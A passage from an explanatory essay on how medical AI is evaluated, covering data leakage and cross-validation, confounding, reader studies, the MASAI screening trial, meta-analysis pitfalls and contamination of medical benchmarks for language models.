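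5. Subtract that AUC from each of the two estimates to get their errors.

After five rounds, each source had played the new hospital once. The mean of the five errors is the bias of the estimate, and their standard deviation (SD) measures how much the error varies from one new hospital to the next. Leinonen and colleagues combine the two:

total error = √(bias² + SD²)

The table gives the results for the AUC averaged equally over the diagnoses. A positive bias means that the estimate was too optimistic.

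| Model | Ordinary: bias | Ordinary: SD | Ordinary: total error | Source-wise: bias | Source-wise: SD | Source-wise: total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.112 | 0.113 | 0.159 | −0.006 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Transformer network | +0.040 | 0.026 | 0.048 | −0.030 | 0.034 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | 0.041 | 0.062 | +0.001 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Decision trees (XGBoost) | +0.068 | 0.033 | 0.076 | +0.004 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

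The ordinary estimate was too high for every model, while the source-wise estimate was about right on average. The source-wise errors varied more for three of the four models, but the total error was still smaller than the ordinary estimate's for all four, though only barely for the transformer. Even with a bias near zero, the estimate for a single new hospital can be far off. For the residual network, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.137, so the estimate could easily be wrong by more than 0.1. The bias is also an average of only five errors, so its standard error is about 0.137/√5, or 0.06.

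The transformer's negative bias probably arises because each round of source-wise cross-validation trains the model on three sources, whereas the final model learns from four and should therefore do a little better. When there are only two or three hospitals, leaving one out removes much of the variety in the training data and can make the estimate too pessimistic.

Leinonen and colleagues also trained a network to identify the source of a recording from the ECG, age and sex. It was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 42.4% for always choosing the largest source. The diagnostic models could have used the source too, although this result doesn't prove that they did. Knowing the source could have helped them because the diagnoses were spread so unevenly across sources. In the largest source, 18% of the recordings were labelled with atrial flutter, a rhythm disorder, compared with 0.4% in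 the source from Shandong. Different patients may account for part of that difference and different labelling practices for the rest.

Based on the published counts, a program that gave every recording from the largest source a high score for atrial flutter, and every other recording a low one, would have an AUC of 0.79 on the mixed data without detecting anything about the heart. In a single new hospital it would give everybody the same score, and its AUC would be 0.5. This failure would show up with a source-wise split of the mixed data but not with a random one.

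Patient overlap is unlikely to explain much of the optimism. Four of the five sources lacked patient codes, so the team couldn't keep every patient's recordings together, but repeat recordings were rare. Before exclusions, the three largest sources had 93,275 recordings from 88,965 patients.

Recordings from an external hospital can also be easier to classify than those from the hospital that supplied the training data. Models trained elsewhere often had their highest AUC in Shandong, sometimes higher than their cross-validated estimate. Almost 60% of the Shandong recordings were normal, and most had only one label, which may have made them easier to classify. A good result in one outside hospital is therefore weak evidence that a model will work in another. Leinonen and colleagues consider a random split of mixed data suitable when hospitals pool their data to build a model for their own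 use, since future patients will come from the same sources.

### How recruitment can predict the diagnosis

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups tried to detect the infection from recordings of coughs, breathing or speech. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, counted 93 papers with promising results by July 2022. In 44 of them the AUC, or a similar measure, was above 0.90.

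The group collected recordings for the UK government from 67,842 people who had taken a laboratory test for the virus, 23,514 of whom tested positive. Each participant read out a sentence, breathed out sharply and coughed. The best of three classifiers, a neural network, did better with the spoken sentence than with the coughs. The network's AUC was 0.846 (95% confidence interval 0.838 to 0.854) when the team divided the participants at random, with nobody in both the training and test sets.

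By the standard of the previous sections, this was a proper test, with more than 10,000 new people. But some participants came from a survey that invited a random sample of the population, so most of them had no symptoms and no infection. Others came from the national testing service, where people usually took a test because they felt ill. As a result, 96% of the infected participants had at least one symptom, compared with 27% of the uninfected.

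Under these conditions, the question "Do you have any symptoms?" is a good test for COVID-19, with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 73%. For a test with only two possible answers, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the question's AUC is 0.85, the same as the network's.

Coppock and colleagues then tested the network on two other groups. They assembled one to resemble the general population, with symptoms in 65% of the infected and 20% of the uninfected. The other had 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, matched so that each combination of recruitment route, age band, gender and six yes-or-no items such as cough and sore throat had equal numbers of both.

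| Test group | AUC of asking about any symptom | AUC of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Participants as recruited | 0.85 | 0.846 |
| Imitation of the general population | 0.73 | 0.733 |
| Matched participants | 0.50 | 0.619 |

The network's AUC falls along with the question's over the first two rows, as one would expect if the network mostly detected audible signs of illness, such as a blocked nose. A patient-wise split could not remove this confound, just as it could not remove the age difference in Little's example.

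The figure of 0.619 comes from matched groups, so it measures how well the network detects infection among people who report the same symptoms. It doesn't estimate performance in the general population, where symptoms differ and the network could use those differences. Among people with the same symptoms, a recording reveals at most a little about infection, and some of that may come from confounds that nobody documented, such as the room in which people made the recording.

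Coppock and colleagues looked for such confounds by replacing each infected person's recording with the most similar one from an uninfected person. The replacements could not contain any effect of the virus, yet the AUC of a simpler classifier fell only from 0.60 to 0.55. They regard this as a hint of confounding, but not proof.

For a health service, the relevant comparison is with a questionnaire, which costs almost nothing. In the data made to resemble the general population, a model that used only symptoms and personal details such as age had an AUC of 0.757, and adding the recordings raised it to 0.787. The team also calculated how many infections each approach would prevent, minus a penalty for needless isolation. Neither approach was better under all the assumptions they tried.

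They repeated the comparison on data from *Sounds of COVID-19* (Han, Xia and colleagues, 2022), which had collected recordings through a phone app. Again, infected people were more likely to report symptoms than uninfected people (84% against 49%). The symptoms model had an AUC of 0.81, while two audio networks had AUCs of 0.68 and 0.66. A reader study would probably not have revealed this weakness. Doctors judging only the recordings would have lacked the answers to questions they normally ask first, so the network could have beaten them without being useful.

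Matching after recruitment excludes most participants because they have no counterpart. The matched test set contained fewer than 4% of the infected participants. Coppock and colleagues therefore advise researchers to plan for matching when they recruit.

### Two tests of PanDerm

Two careful studies of the same model sometimes reach opposite main conclusions. PanDerm is a foundation model for skin disease. Its developers trained a large network on about 2.1 million unlabelled images from 11 sources, then adapted it to particular tasks with labelled examples. *A Multimodal Vision Foundation Model for Clinical Dermatology* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025) reports three reader studies whose results favour PanDerm.

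In one of these, seven experienced dermatologists and five trainees judged series of dermoscopic images (close-ups of the skin taken through a special magnifier), each following one lesion over time. PanDerm's accuracy was 10.2% higher than the average reader's and 3.6% higher than the best reader's. It identified 69 of 89 melanomas from the first image in the series, compared with 29 for the human readers. A low threshold alone could produce such a difference in melanomas identified, but would not normally raise overall accuracy as well.

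The other two studies measured how much PanDerm helped doctors. When 41 clinicians classified pigmented lesions into seven types, their accuracy rose from 69% to 80% with its suggestions. The least competent gained 17 percentage points and the most competent 6. In the third study, 37 readers looked at photographs of 128 skin conditions. With PanDerm's help, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis was among their top three rose from 54% to 63.4%. Neither study establishes that PanDerm alone is as good as a dermatologist, and only the study with 12 readers provides evidence on that.

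*Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared PanDerm with 652 physicians. Yan and three other members of the PanDerm team co-wrote the study, according to the full author list in Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026).

The 1,117 cases came from a platform for testing skill in dermoscopy. Each had a dermoscopic image, at least one ordinary photograph and the patient's history. According to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, the collection included rare and difficult lesions by design and kept the uneven image quality of routine practice. Physicians judged 100 cases at a time and assigned each lesion to one of nine categories.

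| Readers or model | Accuracy over nine categories |
|---|---|
| Physicians with more than 10 years' experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic image only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with photographs and patient data | 66.3% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with less than 1 year's experience | 59.1% |
| An older neural network | 56.7% |

As a group, the experts outscored PanDerm by two cases in a hundred, a statistically significant difference. The standard deviation was 5.7 points for the experts' scores and 3.5 for PanDerm's. If both sets of scores were normally distributed and independent, a randomly chosen expert would beat PanDerm on a 100-case test only about six times in ten.

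When the task was only to separate benign from malignant lesions, the order changed, with PanDerm reaching a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the physicians. Its specificity was 94%, and theirs was 65%. These figures imply a sensitivity of about 70% for PanDerm and about 65% for the average physician.

On these figures, only the experienced physicians had higher sensitivity than PanDerm, although Dermatology Times reports this of the physicians in general. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of them with a malignant lesion, PanDerm would miss 30 cancers and raise 54 false alarms, compared with 35 and 315 for the average physician. The physicians' caution alone can't explain such a large difference, and PanDerm's AUC of 0.91 was also well above the 0.78 for their combined verdict.

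A model can be better at the two-way task and worse at the nine-way one because the tasks count different errors. If it mistakes a basal cell carcinoma, a common and rarely fatal skin cancer, for a melanoma, its answer is correct in the two-way task, since both are malignant, but wrong in the nine-way one. Mistaking one harmless growth for another also counts as an error only in the nine-way task. The nine-way score matters for choosing a treatment, while the two-way score is closer to the decision about whether to take a biopsy.

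This removes most of the conflict between the two papers. Yan and colleagues had their readers look for melanoma, which resembles the two-way task, and PanDerm was strong at that in both studies. Five of their 12 readers were trainees. In the study by Anriot and colleagues, PanDerm also scored 6.3 points higher on the nine-way task than the average of all 652 physicians, whose median age was 33. That study had enough readers to analyse the most experienced separately, and PanDerm did not match that group. Yan and colleagues used repeated images from a single Melbourne hospital, while Anriot and colleagues used a collection with many unusual tumours.

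PanDerm's lower score when given more information seems to be another effect of moving to new data. In *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, McNulty (2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that the training photographs were close-ups, while the test photographs were taken from further away and showed more complex scenes. Many of the cancers that both versions missed seemed to be on the hands and feet, perhaps because public image collections contain few melanomas from there. Most of the readers were French, and most of the patients were of European origin, with few dark-skinned people among them, so the test was realistic specifically for a French clinic.

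### Prospective studies of melanoma

The cases in such collections already have a diagnosis when the readers see them. In a prospective study, researchers enrol patients first and record the doctors' and the classifier's diagnoses before anyone knows the correct one. This makes it harder to choose cases that favour either the doctors or the classifier, although the researchers still decide whom to enrol.

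Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, found 11 prospective studies that used dermoscopy, with more than 2,500 patients in total. On average, the AI systems had a sensitivity of 80.9% and a specificity of 75.6%, while the dermatologists had 78.6% and 75.2%. The authors conclude that the two perform comparably.

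That is weaker evidence of parity than it seems. Nine of the studies reported figures for dermatologists and five for AI, but only three reported both. The averages therefore mostly compare AI on some patients with dermatologists on others, and several of the dermatologists' results are from 2002 to 2009. The confidence interval for the AI systems' sensitivity is also wide, from 63.6% to 94.5%. Most of the studies used lesions that had been selected because they looked suspicious, whereas a clinic has to assess other moles too. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues count this selection as a high risk of bias.

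Only one of the 11 studies gave usable figures for dermatologists working with AI. The dermatologists had a sensitivity of 91.9% and a specificity of 83.7%, but the study included just 38 melanomas, so the margin of error for the sensitivity is nearly nine percentage points.

### The MASAI trial

A randomised trial can show how a clinic's use of AI affects patients, because patients are assigned to it at random. The largest trial to report results so far is MASAI, which assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to breast screening with or without AI in 2021 and 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

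In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal. In the other group, a commercial program first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

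The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are breast cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. They include tumours that the radiologists missed and tumours that grew quickly after the screening.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
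| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers, the trial's main outcome, was 0.88 times as high with AI as without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Screening with AI was non-inferior, because the upper end of the interval was just below the 20% margin (a ratio of 1.20) that the researchers had set before the analysis. The interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers, although AusDoc's headline reported a 12% cut. Specificity was the same in both groups.

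Sensitivity rose by 6.7 percentage points (p = 0.031), but it means something slightly different in a screening trial than it usually does. Researchers can't examine the tissue of 100,000 healthy women, so they count only cancers that are found by screening or diagnosed later. The approximate numbers behind the percentages, calculated from the published rates and group sizes, are as follows.

| | With AI | Without AI |
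|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 340 | 260 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |

The AI group had about 80 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the women were randomly assigned, both groups should have had about the same number of tumours, and a difference of 65 in the total is more than chance would usually produce. Some of the additional tumours would probably have come to light after the two years of follow-up, and finding those early could help the women. Others might never have caused any trouble. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity, and telling them apart requires longer follow-up. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), which is encouraging, but the researchers report these figures descriptively and don't claim a proven difference.

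The clearest benefit was that radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to earlier results from the trial cited in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. A screening programme short of radiologists could adopt the system for that reason alone, provided it misses no more cancers than before.

### Trials and reader studies

MASAI measured the program and the radiologists together, including how they influenced each other. A radiologist who sees a low risk score may look less carefully, and one who sees a mark on the image may recall a woman unnecessarily. Reader studies can also let readers use the program, as two of the PanDerm studies did, but those readers know that no patient depends on their answer. The trial also enrolled women as they came for screening, fewer than one in a hundred of whom had cancer, and followed those with a negative result.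 Follow-up reveals some cancers that both the program and the radiologists missed, which biopsies of suspicious lesions cannot do.

The MASAI trial supports the claim that one radiologist using the program, plus a second for the mammograms with the highest scores, did no worse than two radiologists. A trial like this can't establish that a classifier alone matches radiologists. A radiologist looked at every mammogram, so nobody knows how many cancers the program would have found by itself. Researchers need a reader study to compare the program alone with radiologists.

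Reader studies also need far fewer people. The comparison of a commercial system with 101 radiologists had 653 cancers among 2,652 mammograms, while MASAI needed almost 106,000 women to collect about 775. A trial loses further precision because each woman is in only one group. If the true rates of interval cancer were exactly those that MASAI observed, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about this many women in each group:

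(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.00155 + 0.00176) / (0.00176 − 0.00155)² = about 590,000

That is 11 times the size of MASAI's groups. Trials are also slow. The first women entered MASAI in April 2021 and the final results appeared in January 2026, long enough for a manufacturer to replace its software more than once. Researchers can immediately run a new version on the stored images from an old reader study and learn whether it ranks the cases as well as the old version did, but they can't learn whether radiologists will work with it in the same way.

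## Reviews of the published studies

In a systematic review, researchers search the literature by a fixed procedure, keep every study that meets their criteria and judge them all by the same rules. Many reviews include a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one average. Reviewers can measure how common a fault is across a field, but their averages depend on the quality of the studies and on which results they combine.

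### How many studies split by record

In 2017, Saeb and colleagues argued for patient-wise testing and checked how often other researchers used it. They searched Google Scholar for papers since 2010 that used phones or wearable sensors to predict a medical outcome, and screened the first 200 of 369 results. They kept 62 papers that had several records per person and enough detail to tell how the records were split. For example, a study with more folds than patients must have split by record, because each fold in a patient-wise split needs at least one patient. Of the 62 papers, 28 (45%) split by record and 34 by patient.

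That figure is a rough estimate for one field in the years before 2017. Even a random sample of 62 papers would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and Saeb and colleagues excluded papers that were too vague to classify.

The median error was 5.6% in the record-wise papers and 13.0% in the patient-wise ones. The papers also differed in their diseases, sensors and numbers of people, so the 7.4-point gap is not a reliable estimate of how much record-wise splitting lowers the measured error. If the researchers who split by record also tended to choose easier tasks, some of the gap would have appeared with any split. The gap could also understate the effect if teams with poor patient-wise results tended not to publish them.

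Splitting the same data set both record-wise and patient-wise avoids these problems. Saeb and colleagues did this with phone-sensor data from 30 people performing six activities, such as walking and climbing stairs. The error was about 2% with the record-wise split and 7% with the patient-wise one. The survey of papers is better evidence of how common record-wise splitting was than of how much it inflated the results.

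Other researchers did not seem to cite papers much less often for using record-wise cross-validation. The median number of citations was 9.0 for record-wise papers and 10.5 for patient-wise ones.

In research on Alzheimer's disease, reviewers often could not tell how a study had split its data. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* (2019) lists studies with clear or possible leakage of several kinds and marks ten of them as unclear. Nine of these reported accuracies of 85% to 100% for telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, and the most cited of the ten reported 99%. High accuracy doesn't prove leakage, but the networks of Yagis and colleagues reached such accuracies on this task only with a leaky split.

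*Deep Learning in Alzheimer's disease* (2019) excluded any paper that did not explicitly describe how it prevented leakage. This rule is sensible for a review that aims to estimate accuracy, but it removes the evidence of how common leakage is. *Self-Supervised Pretext Tasks for Alzheimer's Disease Classification using 3D Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) raised the same concern about five studies that had not explained how they split their data.

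Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields, including fields outside medicine. They distinguish eight types of leakage, so the total covers much more than patients who appear in both the training and test data. The total counts only known cases, so it doesn't show what share of all papers is affected.

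Kapoor and Narayanan re-analysed studies that predicted civil wars, in which complex models had seemed far better than logistic regression. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantively better. Leakage can therefore make a model seem better than an older statistical method, just as it can make one seem better than doctors. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet" to check for each type of leakage.

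Recent reviews don't always include the information needed to update the 45%. Liu, Shang and Shan (2025), in *Deep Learning Algorithms in the Diagnosis of Basal Cell Carcinoma Using Dermatoscopy*, reviewed 15 studies of a common skin cancer. They list nine as having a "random split test set" but don't say whether the researchers split by patient or by image. They also give test set sizes in "patients or images" without specifying which.

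The review's data table contains other warning signs. The largest study has 13,603 items in its training set and exactly the same number in its internal test set, with no validation method given. Its classifier may have been cross-validated on the whole collection, or tested on the images it was trained on. Two other studies used different networks but have identical counts of correct and incorrect verdicts on 5,066 items, so at least one set of counts is probably an error or a duplicate. These three studies supply almost three-quarters of the review's internal test data.

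### Comparisons with clinicians up to 2019

*A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals* (Liu, Faes and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known early meta-analysis. It used data from 82 studies with 147 groups of patients (HealthDay News, 2019), but its widely reported comparison of AI with health professionals came from only 14 of those studies. Few studies had tested the models and the professionals on the same sample (Chief Healthcare Executive, *AI Is as Effective as Humans at Diagnosing Disease*, 2019). In the 14 studies, the AI systems had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 92.5%, compared with 86.4% and 90.5% for the professionals (Mathias, *Study: AI equal to humans in medical diagnosis*, 2019).

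In *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (2020), Nagendran, Chen and colleagues reviewed 81 non-randomised studies that compared a neural network with at least one expert on medical images. The abstracts of 61 studies described the AI as at least comparable to clinicians. Yet the reviewers judged 58 of the 81 studies to be at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in the design or analysis could have distorted the results. Only nine of the 81 were prospective, and only six of those took place in a real clinic.

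The median number of experts per study was four. If four experts varied as much as those in the ovarian ultrasound study, the margin of error for their average sensitivity would be about six percentage points, however many images they judged. Outsiders could rarely check the results, because the data were unavailable for 95% of the studies and the code for 93%.

None of the 23 abstracts that called the AI superior mentioned that further prospective trials were needed. Seven papers claimed that their system was ready for clinical use, but only two of those systems had been tested prospectively in a real clinic.

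Nagendran and colleagues also found two completed randomised trials. One tested an AI system for diagnosing cataracts in 350 children at eye clinics in China. The system's diagnoses were correct 87% of the time, compared with 99% for senior consultants. In an earlier, non-randomised test, the same system had reached 98%, which would have suggested that it was nearly as accurate as the consultants. In the other trial, of 1,058 people having a colonoscopy, doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 29% of patients with the help of an AI system and in 20% without it.

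### Averages from different studies

Meta-analyses often compare the average results of all the AI systems with the average results of clinicians, who were tested in only a few of the studies. This can produce a large difference where none exists.

Suppose a classifier and a group of specialists are equally good, and both detect 95% of obvious cases and 75% of subtle ones. Obvious cases make up 80% of the ill patients in the studies that tested the classifier, but only 20% in the studies that tested the specialists.

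Classifier: 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 75% = 91%

Specialists: 0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 75% = 79%

The classifier appears to be 12 points more sensitive only because its patients were easier to diagnose. A larger meta-analysis would estimate both averages more precisely but would not remove the false difference. The melanoma review by Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues has the same weakness.

The averages of 91% and 79% also appear in a real review, *Performance of image-based deep learning models for aortic dissection segmentation and diagnosis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). An aortic dissection is a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. The AI average comes from 20 studies, while the clinician average comes from 13 people in four of those studies. Zhao and colleagues also calculated the AI results for these four studies separately, which allows a fairer comparison.

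Liu, Shang and Shan call their comparison "non–head-to-head". Their AI average comes from 16 data sets, and their dermatologist average comes from five data sets in four of the 15 studies. Adding up the published AI counts from those four studies gives a rough equivalent of the calculation by Zhao and colleagues. For the one study with both an internal and an external test set, the table uses the external one.

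| Sensitivity and specificity | AI, all studies | Clinicians | AI, only the studies that tested clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basal cell carcinoma | 96% and 98% | 75% and 97% | 87% and 99% |
| Aortic dissection | 91% and 92% | 79% and 92% | 93% and 89% |

For basal cell carcinoma, the AI's lead in sensitivity shrinks from 21 percentage points to about 12. The remaining lead is uncertain because it is based on only 119 cancers. The published p-value of 0.008 for the difference in AUC doesn't remove this uncertainty, because it comes from comparing two sets of studies rather than comparing AI with dermatologists.

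For aortic dissection, the AI's lead in sensitivity is slightly larger in the same four studies than in the overall averages, but its specificity is lower than the clinicians'. Among 1,000 patients, 300 of them with a dissection, the overall averages suggest that AI would miss 36 fewer cases than clinicians with no extra false alarms, while the four studies suggest 42 fewer missed cases and 21 more false alarms. Part of the AI's higher sensitivity could therefore come from a lower threshold for diagnosing a dissection.

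Comparing averages from different sets of studies can also make AI look worse than it is. *Deep learning for detecting early gastric cancer with white-light endoscopy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed networks for detecting stomach cancer in images from a camera passed down the throat. Average sensitivity was 91% in 15 internal tests and 82% in four external tests at new hospitals. This gap partly reflects which studies had an external test, since those four already had below-average results internally. Their unweighted average sensitivity was 80% internally and 76% externally, and sensitivity rose in two of the four. Specificity fell from 93% to 83% in the review's averages, but only from 85% to 81% within those four studies.

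### When reviewers conclude that AI is "comparable"

Nieri, Serni and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosis of Oral Cancer With Deep Learning*, accepted only studies that compared diagnostic methods directly. They screened 2,663 records and read 146 papers in full, but 84 of these had no laboratory confirmation of the diagnosis. Eight studies remained, and only three were used in the comparison between AI and experts.

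The three studies had different results. In one, the network's sensitivity and specificity were within a percentage point of those of seven specialists. In another, which used 60 test images, the network was five points less sensitive and 20 points less specific than two specialists. In the third, the network was 19 points more sensitive and six points less specific than a group of senior clinicians.

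On average, AI was 2.4 percentage points more sensitive than the experts (95% interval −9.3 to +20.6) and 4.1 points less specific (−21.8 to +3.8). Nieri and colleagues describe the performance as comparable, but the intervals are too wide to establish that. With a margin of five points, AI would fail a non-inferiority test on both measures. If 100 of 1,000 people with suspicious lesions had cancer, AI could produce anywhere from 34 fewer false alarms than the experts to 196 more, based on the specificity interval.

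The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as low, and none of the eight studies was at low risk of bias. Many included pictures of healthy tissue, which is easier to classify than harmless lesions that resemble cancer. The clinicians also judged from photographs alone, without feeling the lesions or knowing the patients' habits.

Nieri and colleagues also criticised three studies for using cross-validation, on the grounds that the test images were already in the training and validation data. This criticism is too broad, because in properly conducted cross-validation no model is tested on images from its own training set. They don't report whether images of the same patient were in both the training and test sets of a split, which would be more useful to know.

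In the stomach cancer review, Liu, Li and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from similarly weak evidence. They found no significant difference between networks and expert endoscopists in the five studies that had tested both, and called the two comparable. Their odds ratio for specificity was 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.97). The odds are the number of correct verdicts for each wrong one, so an endoscopist with a specificity of 90% has odds of 9. Multiplying 9 by the ends of the interval gives odds of about 2 and 18, or specificities of 66% and 95%. The data are therefore compatible with a network that raises more than three times as many false alarms as the endoscopist.

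Risk-of-bias ratings also depend on the reviewers. Zhao and colleagues rated 18 of their 20 diagnostic studies as low risk, although all 20 had a case-control design. In this design, researchers choose people already known to be ill or healthy, which can leave out the doubtful cases that make diagnosis difficult. Zhao and colleagues reasoned correctly that knowing the diagnosis can't sway a program as it can a doctor, but the studies may still have left out doubtful cases.

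### An audit of claims in 2025 and 2026

*Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (Feng, 2026) shows how far researchers' claims go beyond their evidence. Multimodal models combine different kinds of data, such as a scan and a blood test. The audit covers studies that compared these models with simpler ones, so it doesn't measure whether AI matches clinicians.

Feng reassessed 81 studies from an earlier review and added a sample of newer ones. A PubMed search for January 2025 to September 2026 produced 926 records, which a language model sorted into three groups by title and abstract. Feng then drew a random sample from each group.

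| Result of the automatic screening | Records | Sampled | Eligible on full reading | Records that each one represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 386 | 120 | 83 | 3.5 |
| Accepted at first, then rejected | 153 | 25 | 8 | 7.7 |
| Rejected twice | 387 | 25 | 5 | 16.8 |

Sampling the rejected records corrects for the language model's mistakes. The weighted count gives an estimated 434 eligible studies in the whole collection, and the screening had rejected about a third of them.

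Of the 96 recent studies, 83 claimed more than good predictive performance. The weighted estimate for all eligible studies is 87.7% (95% confidence interval 80.0% to 93.1%). Most of these claims were mild. In 71 studies, the claim was that the model was or might be useful in practice, and in the other 12 it was that the model would improve care.

The amount of evidence behind a study made little difference to whether it claimed clinical value. None of the 177 studies in the audit had tested a model prospectively. Among the recent studies, 71 had also not analysed whether using the model at a chosen threshold would do more good than harm, yet 60 of those 71 claimed clinical value. Feng coded the studies alone, but a second reviewer recoded 36 of them and agreed on the type of claim in 86%.

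The share of studies that analysed the consequences of decisions rose from 10% in the earlier review to an estimated 24%, but the share that tested the combined model against a separate model for every data source fell from 69% to 46%. Leaving out a strong comparison model makes a new model look better, much as choosing inexperienced readers does in a comparison with doctors. For 78 studies that had tested every source, Feng calculated that omitting the best single-source model would have raised the average gain in AUC from 0.046 to 0.108.

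### What authors should report

The most relevant reporting guidelines are STARD-AI, a checklist for diagnostic studies, and TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for prediction models. According to *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer*, TRIPOD+AI covers how researchers developed a model and validated it internally, which is where a paper should describe its data split. STARD covers the test, the reference standard, their timing and the path of patients through the study, and recommends a flow diagram. If the diagram counts patients as well as images, it can show how many people a large number of records came from.

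The *STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* also lists the test's intended use and how it would fit into clinical work as items to report, which helps readers judge whether the split matches that use. STARD's item on masking covers only one aspect of the clinicians in a comparison. To assess a parity claim, readers also need to know how many specialists took part, how experienced they were, what information they had and whether they helped set the reference standard.

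Authors often omit items on the checklists. Nagendran and colleagues checked their 81 studies against 29 items from the original TRIPOD and found 12 items that fewer than half of the studies met. *Detecting papilloedema as a marker of raised intracranial pressure using artificial intelligence* reviewed 27 studies of swelling of the optic nerve and found that most fell short of CLAIM, a similar checklist for medical imaging. Most did not report patients' clinical and demographic information in their results.

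A paper can also follow a reporting guideline and still describe a bad study. If the authors state that they split 1,000 images at random, with ten from each patient, they have reported the split properly, but their accuracy figure is still inflated. Reviewers use a separate tool, PROBAST+AI, to judge whether a study's participants, data, outcomes and analysis are likely to have biased its results.

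## General-purpose models compared with doctors on simulated cases

Each classifier discussed so far learned a single task from data its developers had collected. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict text from much of the public web, a stage called pretraining. It can then answer medical questions that nobody specifically trained it on. Researchers often compare these models with doctors on simulated cases. Some cases are write-ups of real patients that a participant works through on a screen, and others are scenarios performed by actors.

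Patient-wise cross-validation doesn't work for a general-purpose model. To keep each patient on one side of the split, researchers would need to know which patients are in the training data, and nobody outside the company that made the model can list everything in that data. Even the company could miss some patients, since an unusual case may appear in a journal article, a lecture and a student's revision notes, with no patient code to connect them. Cross-validation would also require pretraining a new model for every fold, which is far too expensive.

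Contamination is the presence of test cases in a model's training data. A published case report normally gives the diagnosis, so a model trained on it may reproduce the answer from the first few details, much as a classifier can match a record to a patient in its training data after a record-wise split. The developers of an image classifier can usually check what share of the test cases was in its training data, but outsiders testing a language model can't. If a model was trained on 40% of the test cases, and solves 95% of those and 60% of the others, it will score 74%, and a better model trained on none of them could get the same score.

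### Newer, private and renewed cases

The simplest remedy is to use cases published after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. The model can't have read those reports, although it may have read an earlier account of the same patient, such as a conference abstract. The same cases may not be suitable for testing the next model, because its training data may include them.

*LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on cases published during and after the period their training data covered. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved up to 45.0% of the earlier cases and nearly ten percentage points fewer of the later ones. Other models showed the same pattern. Contamination could explain part of the drop, but models may also fail on newer cases because they don't know new treatments, and the newer cases could have been harder. The score on newer cases is still the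 better guide for a hospital choosing a model, because its future patients will also come after the training period.

Using private cases, such as a hospital's own records or scenarios written for one study, avoids testing a model on cases it has already read on the web. But outsiders can't inspect private cases for errors or check how hard they are. The cases can also stop being private if researchers submit them to an online service that keeps its users' text. Like any test set, they lose their value if a team uses them to choose between versions of a system.

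The third remedy is to keep replacing the test. LiveClin is a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) built from recently published case reports. Wang and colleagues plan to replace all of it every January and July, which is estimated to take 11 days of work and cost $53,500 each time. They also keep a private version, updated monthly, to catch developers who tune their models to the public questions. GPT-5 scored 35.5% on cases from the first half of 2025, 36.8% on those from July and 34.1% on those from August, so there was no sign of such tuning. For LiveClin to support claims that models match doctors, doctors will have to take each new edition too, because editions may differ in difficulty.

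### Doctors and models on LiveClin

The first edition has 1,407 cases and 6,605 questions. For each case, OpenAI's o3 model wrote three to six multiple-choice questions with ten options each, following the patient from the first examination to long-term treatment. A team of 239 physicians helped check them. A case counts as solved only if every answer is right, which makes the scores look low. The best of the 26 models solved 35.7% of the cases. Cases average 4.7 questions, so if errors were independent, this would correspond to answering about 80% of individual questions correctly (0.80 to the power of 4.7 is about 0.35).

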